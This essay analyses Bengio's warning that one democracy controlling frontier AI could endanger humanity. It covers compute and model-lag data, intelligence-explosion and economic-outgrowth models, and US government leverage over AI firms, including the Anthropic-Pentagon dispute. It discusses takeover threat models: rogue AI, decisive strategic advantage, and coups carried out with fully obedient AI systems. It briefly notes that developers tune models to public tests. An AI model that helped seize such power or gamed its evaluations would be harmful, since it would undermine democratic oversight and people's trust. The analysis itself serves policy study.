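# The risks of a single democracy controlling the most advanced AI

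## The argument and its terms

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a September 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, that all of humanity could be in danger if a single democracy controls the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and "a significant and unusual political event cripples democracy in that country". The country at issue today is the United States, and its nearest rival is China.

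Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which trains large artificial neural networks on data. For most of his career he gave little thought to the harm his field might do. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* he recalls expecting human-level AI to be decades or centuries away. ChatGPT and GPT-4, both released by the American company OpenAI, led him to cut that estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also concluded that nobody yet knew how to keep an autonomous AI system under control.

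He wrote the essay because he worried that regulation might fail and wanted a plan B, as he explains in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*. His main concern was "rogue" AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person chose those goals. He proposed that a network of independent laboratories in several democracies should research defences. The sentence about a crippled democracy gives one of his reasons for not leaving that work to one country. Because he gives this reason only one sentence, the reader has to fill in the steps of the argument from the rest of the essay and his later writing.

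In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), Yoshua Bengio treats the concentration of power among strong actors as a separate catastrophic risk, alongside destruction by weak actors and loss of control to rogue AI. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a 2026 interview with the publication Transformer, he said that too few people pay attention to how politicians might use AI against their opponents.

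Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. One democracy controls the most capable AI.
2. That control gives it great power over other countries.
3. The democracy can fail.
4. Whoever takes over inherits control of the AI.
5. No other state is then strong enough to balance it.

The conclusion holds only if all five steps happen, so its probability is the product of five probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If each step had a 50% chance, the result would be about 3%. That figure is only an illustration, since Bengio gives no estimate. The steps also affect one another. If AI helps a leader break a democracy, the third step becomes more likely once the first is true, so multiplying the historical rate of democratic breakdown by the odds of an American lead would give too low an answer.

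Bengio thinks even a tiny probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable. This doesn't settle what to do, because the alternatives carry risks too. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, shares much of Bengio's worry about concentrated power, but he told Selcuk Gultasli in the interview *Tom Davidson* that a world in which China raced ahead while the West lagged would be very dangerous.

### Controlling the most advanced AI

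*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for it, so the systems that qualify change as the technology improves. GPT-4 was at the frontier when Bengio wrote his essay and is far behind it now. A country therefore has to keep building new systems to stay at the frontier. The relevant measure is its *lead*, the time by which its best systems are ahead of the best elsewhere. If Chinese laboratories reach in June what American laboratories had reached the previous December, the American lead is six months.

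Building and running these systems takes *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Bengio (2024) points out in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that a developer needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading system but can then run many copies of it at once. If the system were as good at research as a top scientist, the copies would amount to hundreds of thousands of automated workers.

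Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. A thief who copies a leading system's weights has most of what the developer spent its money on, and a company that publishes its weights can't take them back.

*Control* of frontier AI is the practical power to decide who may build, run or use the most capable systems. Engineers use the word differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes stopping it. A government could have full political control of an AI system and still lack control in the engineers' sense.

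How close does the United States come to the first premise? Davidson told Gultasli that all the leading AI companies are American, that most of the relevant data centres are in the United States, and that China is the only other country able to build such systems at scale. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces. But this figure measures what businesses buy, and a Chinese model could match the American ones in capability without selling much to businesses.

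The premise would be false if China drew level, or if several democracies shared the frontier. Murad Hemmadi, a journalist at the Canadian outlet The Logic, reports that Bengio himself says middle powers (influential countries that do not lead in AI) can still compete at the frontier if they work together. Espionage could also undo a lead, and some analysts expect it to do so quickly, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

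### Power over other countries

Bengio's conclusion depends on what the systems can do, since a lead in office software would not put humanity in danger. In his later writing, he considers two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would equal or surpass people at almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, which remains a theoretical possibility, would far surpass the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

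AI systems good enough to do AI research could help build better systems, which would in turn do better research. A country that is a few months ahead when this begins could pull much further ahead before the others reach the same point. Whoever sets the goals of the resulting superintelligence would then have better science, planning and persuasion than any rival organisation. In his 2024 paper, Bengio warns that the first to control a superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building one. Strategists call this degree of superiority, which would let one actor impose its will on all the others, a *decisive strategic advantage*.

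This step faces serious objections. The political scientist James Fearon, whose objections Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligent attempts to disarm it. Sceptics add that even a brilliant design must go through procurement and production before it has any practical effect. If either point holds, a country could have far better AI than its rivals and still be unable to dictate to a nuclear power.

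A weaker version of the premise would still hold. Davidson compares access to advanced AI with access to highly talented people. By that analogy, a country whose armed forces and intelligence services lacked access would be badly weakened, and one that depended on a foreign supplier would find it hard to refuse that supplier anything. Such dependence would let the supplier coerce the country, but it probably would not, by itself, endanger humanity as a whole.

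### How a democracy fails

Bengio's phrase about an unusual event suggests a *political shock*, a sudden event that disrupts constitutional government, such as a coup, a contested election or emergency rule. South Korea had one on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament voted against it within hours, and he withdrew it.

In a *self-coup*, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra powers. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru did this in April 1992, less than two years after winning an election, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists the self-coup among the takeovers that automated armed forces could make more likely, along with seizures by foreign enemies and by people at the companies that build the weapons.

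*Democratic backsliding* is a slower process in which an elected government weakens elections, courts, the legislature and civil liberties, often through steps that each look lawful. The United States is a current example. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates the world's political systems, says in its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) that the country has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) attributes this to the growth of presidential power at the expense of checks and balances. V-Dem's category of liberal democracy requires limits on the executive as well as free elections, so a country can drop out of it and still hold elections that the government may lose.

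Bengio probably means to include backsliding, even though it fits the word "event" badly. Elsewhere in the essay he writes of democracies turning into authoritarian states and of governments using AI for surveillance and policing to tighten their hold on power. Slow decline may even be the harder case for anyone who hopes to keep AI out of the wrong hands, because there may be no obvious moment for an engineer or a general to stop cooperating. Peruvian officials, by contrast, knew on which day the constitution had been suspended.

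This premise is false only if rich, long-established democracies are close to immune from breakdown. The argument is also weaker if breakdowns tend to be short, as South Korea's one-night breakdown was, because a ruler would then have little time to use the AI.

### Companies, heads of government and the state

The statement that a democracy controls AI can mean at least three things, and the fourth premise, about inheritance, works out differently for each.

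Private companies based in the democracy, rather than its government, may control the AI. Bengio wrote in 2024 that frontier AI development was fully in private hands. Davidson gave Gultasli the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. Anthropic held it back from wide release and shared it mainly with American firms. As far as Davidson knew, the US government was the only one with direct access. In such a case, a president who tried to seize power would not automatically get the AI and would have to persuade or force the company to provide it. But the usurper could also be the company's own chief executive, whom voters can't remove. Davidson imagines a chief executive directing millions of superintelligent systems towards gaining political power.

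Alternatively, a president or prime minister may command the systems directly. Davidson worries about how obedient the systems would be in this case. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order and civil servants can stall, so a leader who wants to break the law needs the consent of many people. Developers could build AI systems to follow every instruction, and a leader with enough of them would need far fewer willing people. In a self-coup, the leader who breaks the constitution already gives the orders, so control does not have to be transferred.

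The state may instead control AI under law, with the legislature, courts and agencies each having a say in how the government uses it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes how voters are supposed to keep such a state accountable, by removing a government whose goals drift from theirs. It also describes how this control can be reversed, when those in power restrict what citizens may say. A usurper would have to overcome the courts and the legislature before he could use the AI freely. He would then inherit the state's legal powers over AI companies, including any that an earlier legislature had granted to a government it trusted.

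This leaves Bengio with a difficulty he partly acknowledges, which is that stronger state control protects against the companies but also makes the state more worth seizing. In 2023 he cautioned that licensing rules confining powerful AI to a few laboratories could give the people who run them too much power. A year later he argued that governments must have substantial visibility into the technology and control over it. In the same paper he called for new checks so that nobody could use superintelligence for their own benefit, "up to and including a self-coup".

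Inheritance fails if the systems can't run without people who would refuse to serve the new ruler, or if courts and agencies keep control of the AI throughout the crisis. The number of people needed to run a frontier system therefore matters politically as well as technically, and it may fall as the AI takes over more of the work.

### Whether other states could balance it

Bengio's remedy is for a group of democracies to develop AI together. If one of them fell, he writes, the remaining members would have comparable AI power. With a single leader, there is no such group. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as defining it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

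If China is close behind in AI, an American autocrat would face a nuclear-armed rival with AI of similar strength and could not simply dictate to the world. This premise would then be false. Americans would still suffer under the autocrat, but the claim about all of humanity would lose its main support.

Bengio has a second reason to fear authoritarian control, besides conquest. He thinks dictators make worse decisions about dangerous technology, because nobody corrects them and because they care more about keeping power than about risks to everyone else. Such a regime might build a rogue AI by accident. A rival of equal strength can deter an attack but not a mistake, and it may make a mistake more likely if the two are racing. The fifth premise therefore matters much more to the fear of domination than to the fear of an accident.

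### Harm without a breakdown

What would happen if the leading democracy failed is a separate question from how its lead affects other states while it remains a democracy. Only the first two premises are relevant to the second question.

Davidson's fears for Europe are mostly of this kind. He told Gultasli that the United States might promise its allies access to advanced AI and later put tariffs on that access or cut it off. Rendall and colleagues worry that a rival state might act before an opponent gains a decisive advantage, and that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. An elected government that obeys its own courts could create either danger with the full support of its voters, because the people harmed would live abroad and have no vote.

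## How large one country's lead is and how long it could last

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power and a few months ahead in the quality of its best models. A rival can copy a model much faster than it can build a chip industry, so the lead in computing power will probably last longer than the lead in model quality.

### Who has the chips

The research institute Epoch AI used customs records and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that the United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the shares in May 2025 at about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Segal compares the performance of chip clusters, not the total stock of chips, so the difference between the estimates doesn't mean that China's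 share has fallen.

China's share is smaller still when counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

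The Chinese figures are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. If the true number were at the top of the range, China's total would be about 50% larger, but still only about a fifth of the American total.

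Chinese chipmakers can't yet make up the shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Nvidia's would equal 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. American export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and Huawei's manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply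 that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei makes up some of the gap between its chips and Nvidia's by linking more of them into one system, 384 compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, so the gap is probably wider in practice than on paper.

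The United States could narrow its lead with one trade decision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The American lead also depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. A war there would hurt both countries, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in chip supply.

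### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than one would expect from the chip figures. Most published estimates compare *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, with *closed* models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

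Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average four months behind the world's best models between January and May 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

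Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot, received a score of 151.6 from Epoch when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, an American model, had scored 153.5 five months earlier, though the margins of error overlap. Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI, also American, released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

Epoch gives two reasons why its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best systems, as with Anthropic's Mythos. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months instead of four. That estimate may be too high, because people who run private tests often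 use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

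AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But AISI tested only a few simulated networks, and none had active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which may have lowered their scores slightly. The results apply only to hacking. Most importantly, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded.

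Later tests suggest that Chinese developers did not match those jumps quickly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months and ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

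A lead of four to eight months fits most of this evidence, and it would be longer if it included systems that American companies have not released. The lead shows no clear trend, since Epoch's general measure rose from three months to four while AISI's measure for hacking fell.

Chinese companies stay close behind with a tenth of the compute partly because a follower can reach a known result with less computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. But compute is also used to run models. If both countries had equally good models, the one with seven times the chips could run roughly seven times as many copies, which would matter a great deal once the copies could do the work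 of engineers or soldiers.

### How a few months could become a large advantage

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, *L* months behind, and capability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then always *L*/*d* doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the rival's. The same lead in months is worth much more when progress is fast:

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a 4-month lead | Ratio with an 8-month lead |
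|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 16 | 256 |

One possible measure of capability that can double is effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the effective compute behind the best models was growing more than thirtyfold a year, including improvements made after the main training. At that rate, it doubles about every two and a half months, so a country with a four-month lead has about three times as much effective compute behind its best models. But three times the effective compute does not mean three times the military power, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

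Progress could become much faster if AI did the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because the number of researchers grows slowly. They estimate that the total cognitive work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI can do about as much of this work as humans, total effort would grow at close to the AI rate. They expect this to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, with the fastest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science and slower gains where experiments take a long time.

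More effort does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries may get harder to make. In a simple model, AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and its capability doubles *r* times whenever the total research done so far doubles. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If *r* is 2, each doubling of the research total takes half as long as the last, so the growth rate keeps rising. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last, so the growth rate keeps falling. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose critique Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest, argues that good ideas do become harder to find.

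The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the feedback has arguably begun, because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. The jump in hacking ability that AISI recorded in April is also consistent with this. But general capability is improving only slightly faster than before, if at all. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 7 points in the eight months before GPT-5 and by about 9 in the eight and a half months after it. The yearly rate therefore went from roughly 11 points to 13, a difference well within the margin of error. Higher spending could explain an increase of that size without any feedback.

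If the feedback takes hold, a four-month lead could still be temporary. The rival would begin the same acceleration four months later and close in once the leader's progress slowed. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to do something lasting, such as stopping the rival's programme. That possibility gives the rival a reason to fear falling further behind.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

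Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores how the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dictate to every other state, through economic growth rather than the more obvious military route. It would grow, without attacking anyone, until the rest of the world's output was negligible by comparison. Davidson calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly.

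If a country with 25% of world output grew at 30% a year while everyone else grew at 3%, both as continuous rates, it would produce half of world output after about four years and 90% after about 12. Its output would start at one third of everyone else's, and that ratio would grow by a factor of *e*^(0.27*t*) in *t* years. To reach 90%, the country would have to produce nine times as much as the others combined, so the ratio would have to rise 27-fold, which takes ln 27 / 0.27 ≈ 12 years.

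The result depends almost entirely on the leader continuing to outgrow the others. If the others grew at 20%, the leader would take 33 years to reach the same share. If they matched the leader's growth rate after five years, its share would stop rising at 56%. The leader's economy must also become about 39 times as large in those 12 years, which requires building enough power stations, mines and factories.

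Davidson does not rely on fixed rates. At present an economy can't simply buy more workers with its extra output, but with AGI and robots it could. More output would pay for more AI labour, which would produce more output, so growth would keep accelerating. In his simplest version every economy follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. An economy that is twice as large then grows twice as fast, and the biggest pulls away from the rest even though all of them obey the same rule. The formula gives infinite output after a finite time, so it can hold only for a while. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

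Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. If every country had the same AI and the United States, with 25% of world output, did not trade with the others, the other 75% would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This is a single historical case, and Britain's competitors could not download its inventions. The United States and its allies would have an easier start as a bloc, since they already produce more than half of world output.

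No country is self-sufficient. To make advanced chips alone, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines a sudden split that cuts every country's output to a third. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

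Members of a bloc might also hesitate because, if 51 equal partners can cut off 49 others and leave them behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

An economic lead could still fade once the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests the leader might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But if each country could claim resources only in proportion to its output, claiming them would preserve an existing dominance, not create one.

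### Copying, theft and physical limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new method first has to become a useful product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners got the full benefit of electric motors only after redesigning their factories around them. Safety requirements slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where errors can kill. On this view, the best model doesn't bring 30% growth, and rivals have years to catch up before the difference matters much. The argument is weaker for hacking, because an attacker with a good enough system can use it at once without reorganising anything.

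Physical production sets another limit. The AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so it doubles roughly every nine months. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue once the top companies use most of the world's chips. They could then expand only as fast as the factories do, and the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year. This limit would apply to a 39-fold expansion of a whole economy, although research that improves software on existing chips would escape it for a time.

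Davidson regards copying as the most convincing objection to his argument. A follower can imitate discoveries that the leader had to make. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with more computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques. Rivals can also train their own systems on the answers of one they rent online, which is called distillation, or buy a robot and take it apart. But copies may have weak spots. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks.

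A country that stole the leading system's weights would immediately have an equally good model, but with a tenth of the chips it could run far fewer copies and would find it harder to build the next version. A commenter on LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, expects theft to become much harder once AI does the research, because no human employee would then know the important secrets and foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. This assumes that the AI systems don't leak the secrets and that the leader's cyber defences hold. The commenter thinks a lead of years would be enough for a country to outgrow the rest of the world, and that a lead of months might be.

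Ordinary business would also spread the technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their systems abroad. Davidson gives the example of an American system that teaches German workers to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and any robots they built, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

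The US government could prevent this by cutting off foreign users, but its own companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. To shut out other democracies, it would have to block thousands of profitable sales and leave Americans poorer for a time. Davidson doubts that today's United States could coordinate this or would want to. He thinks a US-led bloc might cut off authoritarian countries, as an extension of current export controls. A small group that had taken power in a coup might cut off every other country, because it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy and would not have to persuade voters or companies to accept the losses.

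## What hold a government has over the companies that build the AI

Companies build the leading American AI systems and pay for nearly all of the work themselves. Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. Early work on nuclear physics and the internet relied on public money, which gave the government a say in both from the start. It has no such position in AI, so its control over the companies comes from what it can buy, forbid, demand or take.

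### The government's powers

| Power | Who can use it | Rough speed | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Heads of agencies | Days | Federal courts; a new law |
| Export law | Commerce Department | Immediate | Mainly Congress; courts have little room |
| Defence production | President and his delegates | Days to weeks | Courts; Congress, by not renewing the act |
| Emergency powers | President | Immediate | Courts; two-thirds of both houses of Congress |
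| Classification | President and officials he authorises | Immediate | Congress; courts, rarely |
| Investigation | Regulators, prosecutors, committees of Congress | Weeks for documents, often years for a result | Courts |
| Informal pressure | President and senior officials | Minutes | Courts, after the event |
| Nationalisation | President, with an act of Congress | Months | Congress and the courts |

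Procurement law lets agencies choose their suppliers. Two statutes also let the defence secretary exclude a company as a *supply chain risk*. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, because it feared sabotage of military computer systems. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

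The government can use export law to restrict a company's foreign business. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips or software abroad, and it can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The department can stop a company from selling a model abroad, but export law does not let it take the model for the government's own use.

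Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can control how the market distributes the materials and services that the work needs, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. If the president claimed most of the country's AI chips this way, no company could train a frontier model outside a government project, even though the government would not own any of the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that opinions differ on whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

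The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to cut an AI company off from overseas customers and investors within hours, but it gives him much less power over business between two American firms. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency. The president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

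Classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it affects AI companies mainly through their government contracts. A company needs a clearance to do classified work, and officials can withdraw it. Investigators can demand a company's documents even if it has no government contracts, but if the company refuses, they usually have to ask a court to enforce the demand.

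In April 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. A president who wants to nationalise an AI company therefore needs an act of Congress, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay the owners. This protection works less well for AI than it did for steel, because a government that seized an AI company could copy its model weights on the first day and still have them after a court made it return the company.

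A government can also pressure a company informally, without relying on a statute. A president can threaten a company in public, and its customers may start to leave before any court reviews the threat. The Supreme Court confirmed in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not punish speech by coercing the speaker's business partners. But a company has to sue to get that protection, and if it gives in quietly, no court will review the pressure.

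### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the best test of these powers so far. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

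In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that surveillance law predated what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

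Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Judge Lin later pointed out, the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated the company as essential to it.

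Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off access that day. On 2 and 3 March, the Pentagon wrote a four-page risk memorandum and formally designated Anthropic under both statutes.

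More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about dealing with it. The company estimated that it would lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. Yet the Pentagon kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

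### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. In her final ruling on 27 August, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, and that section 3252 covers hostile sabotage, of which she found no evidence.

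The Pentagon warned in March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon installed it. Government lawyers then argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin treated this change as a sign that security was not the government's real reason.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and her order binds agencies but not Trump himself. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, report that she cancelled the section 3252 designation outright. But the designation under the 2018 act remained in force, and Michael said after the ruling that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's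 *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that second designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that judges should hesitate to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict when the harm from leaving the designation in place was financial and fell on one company. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

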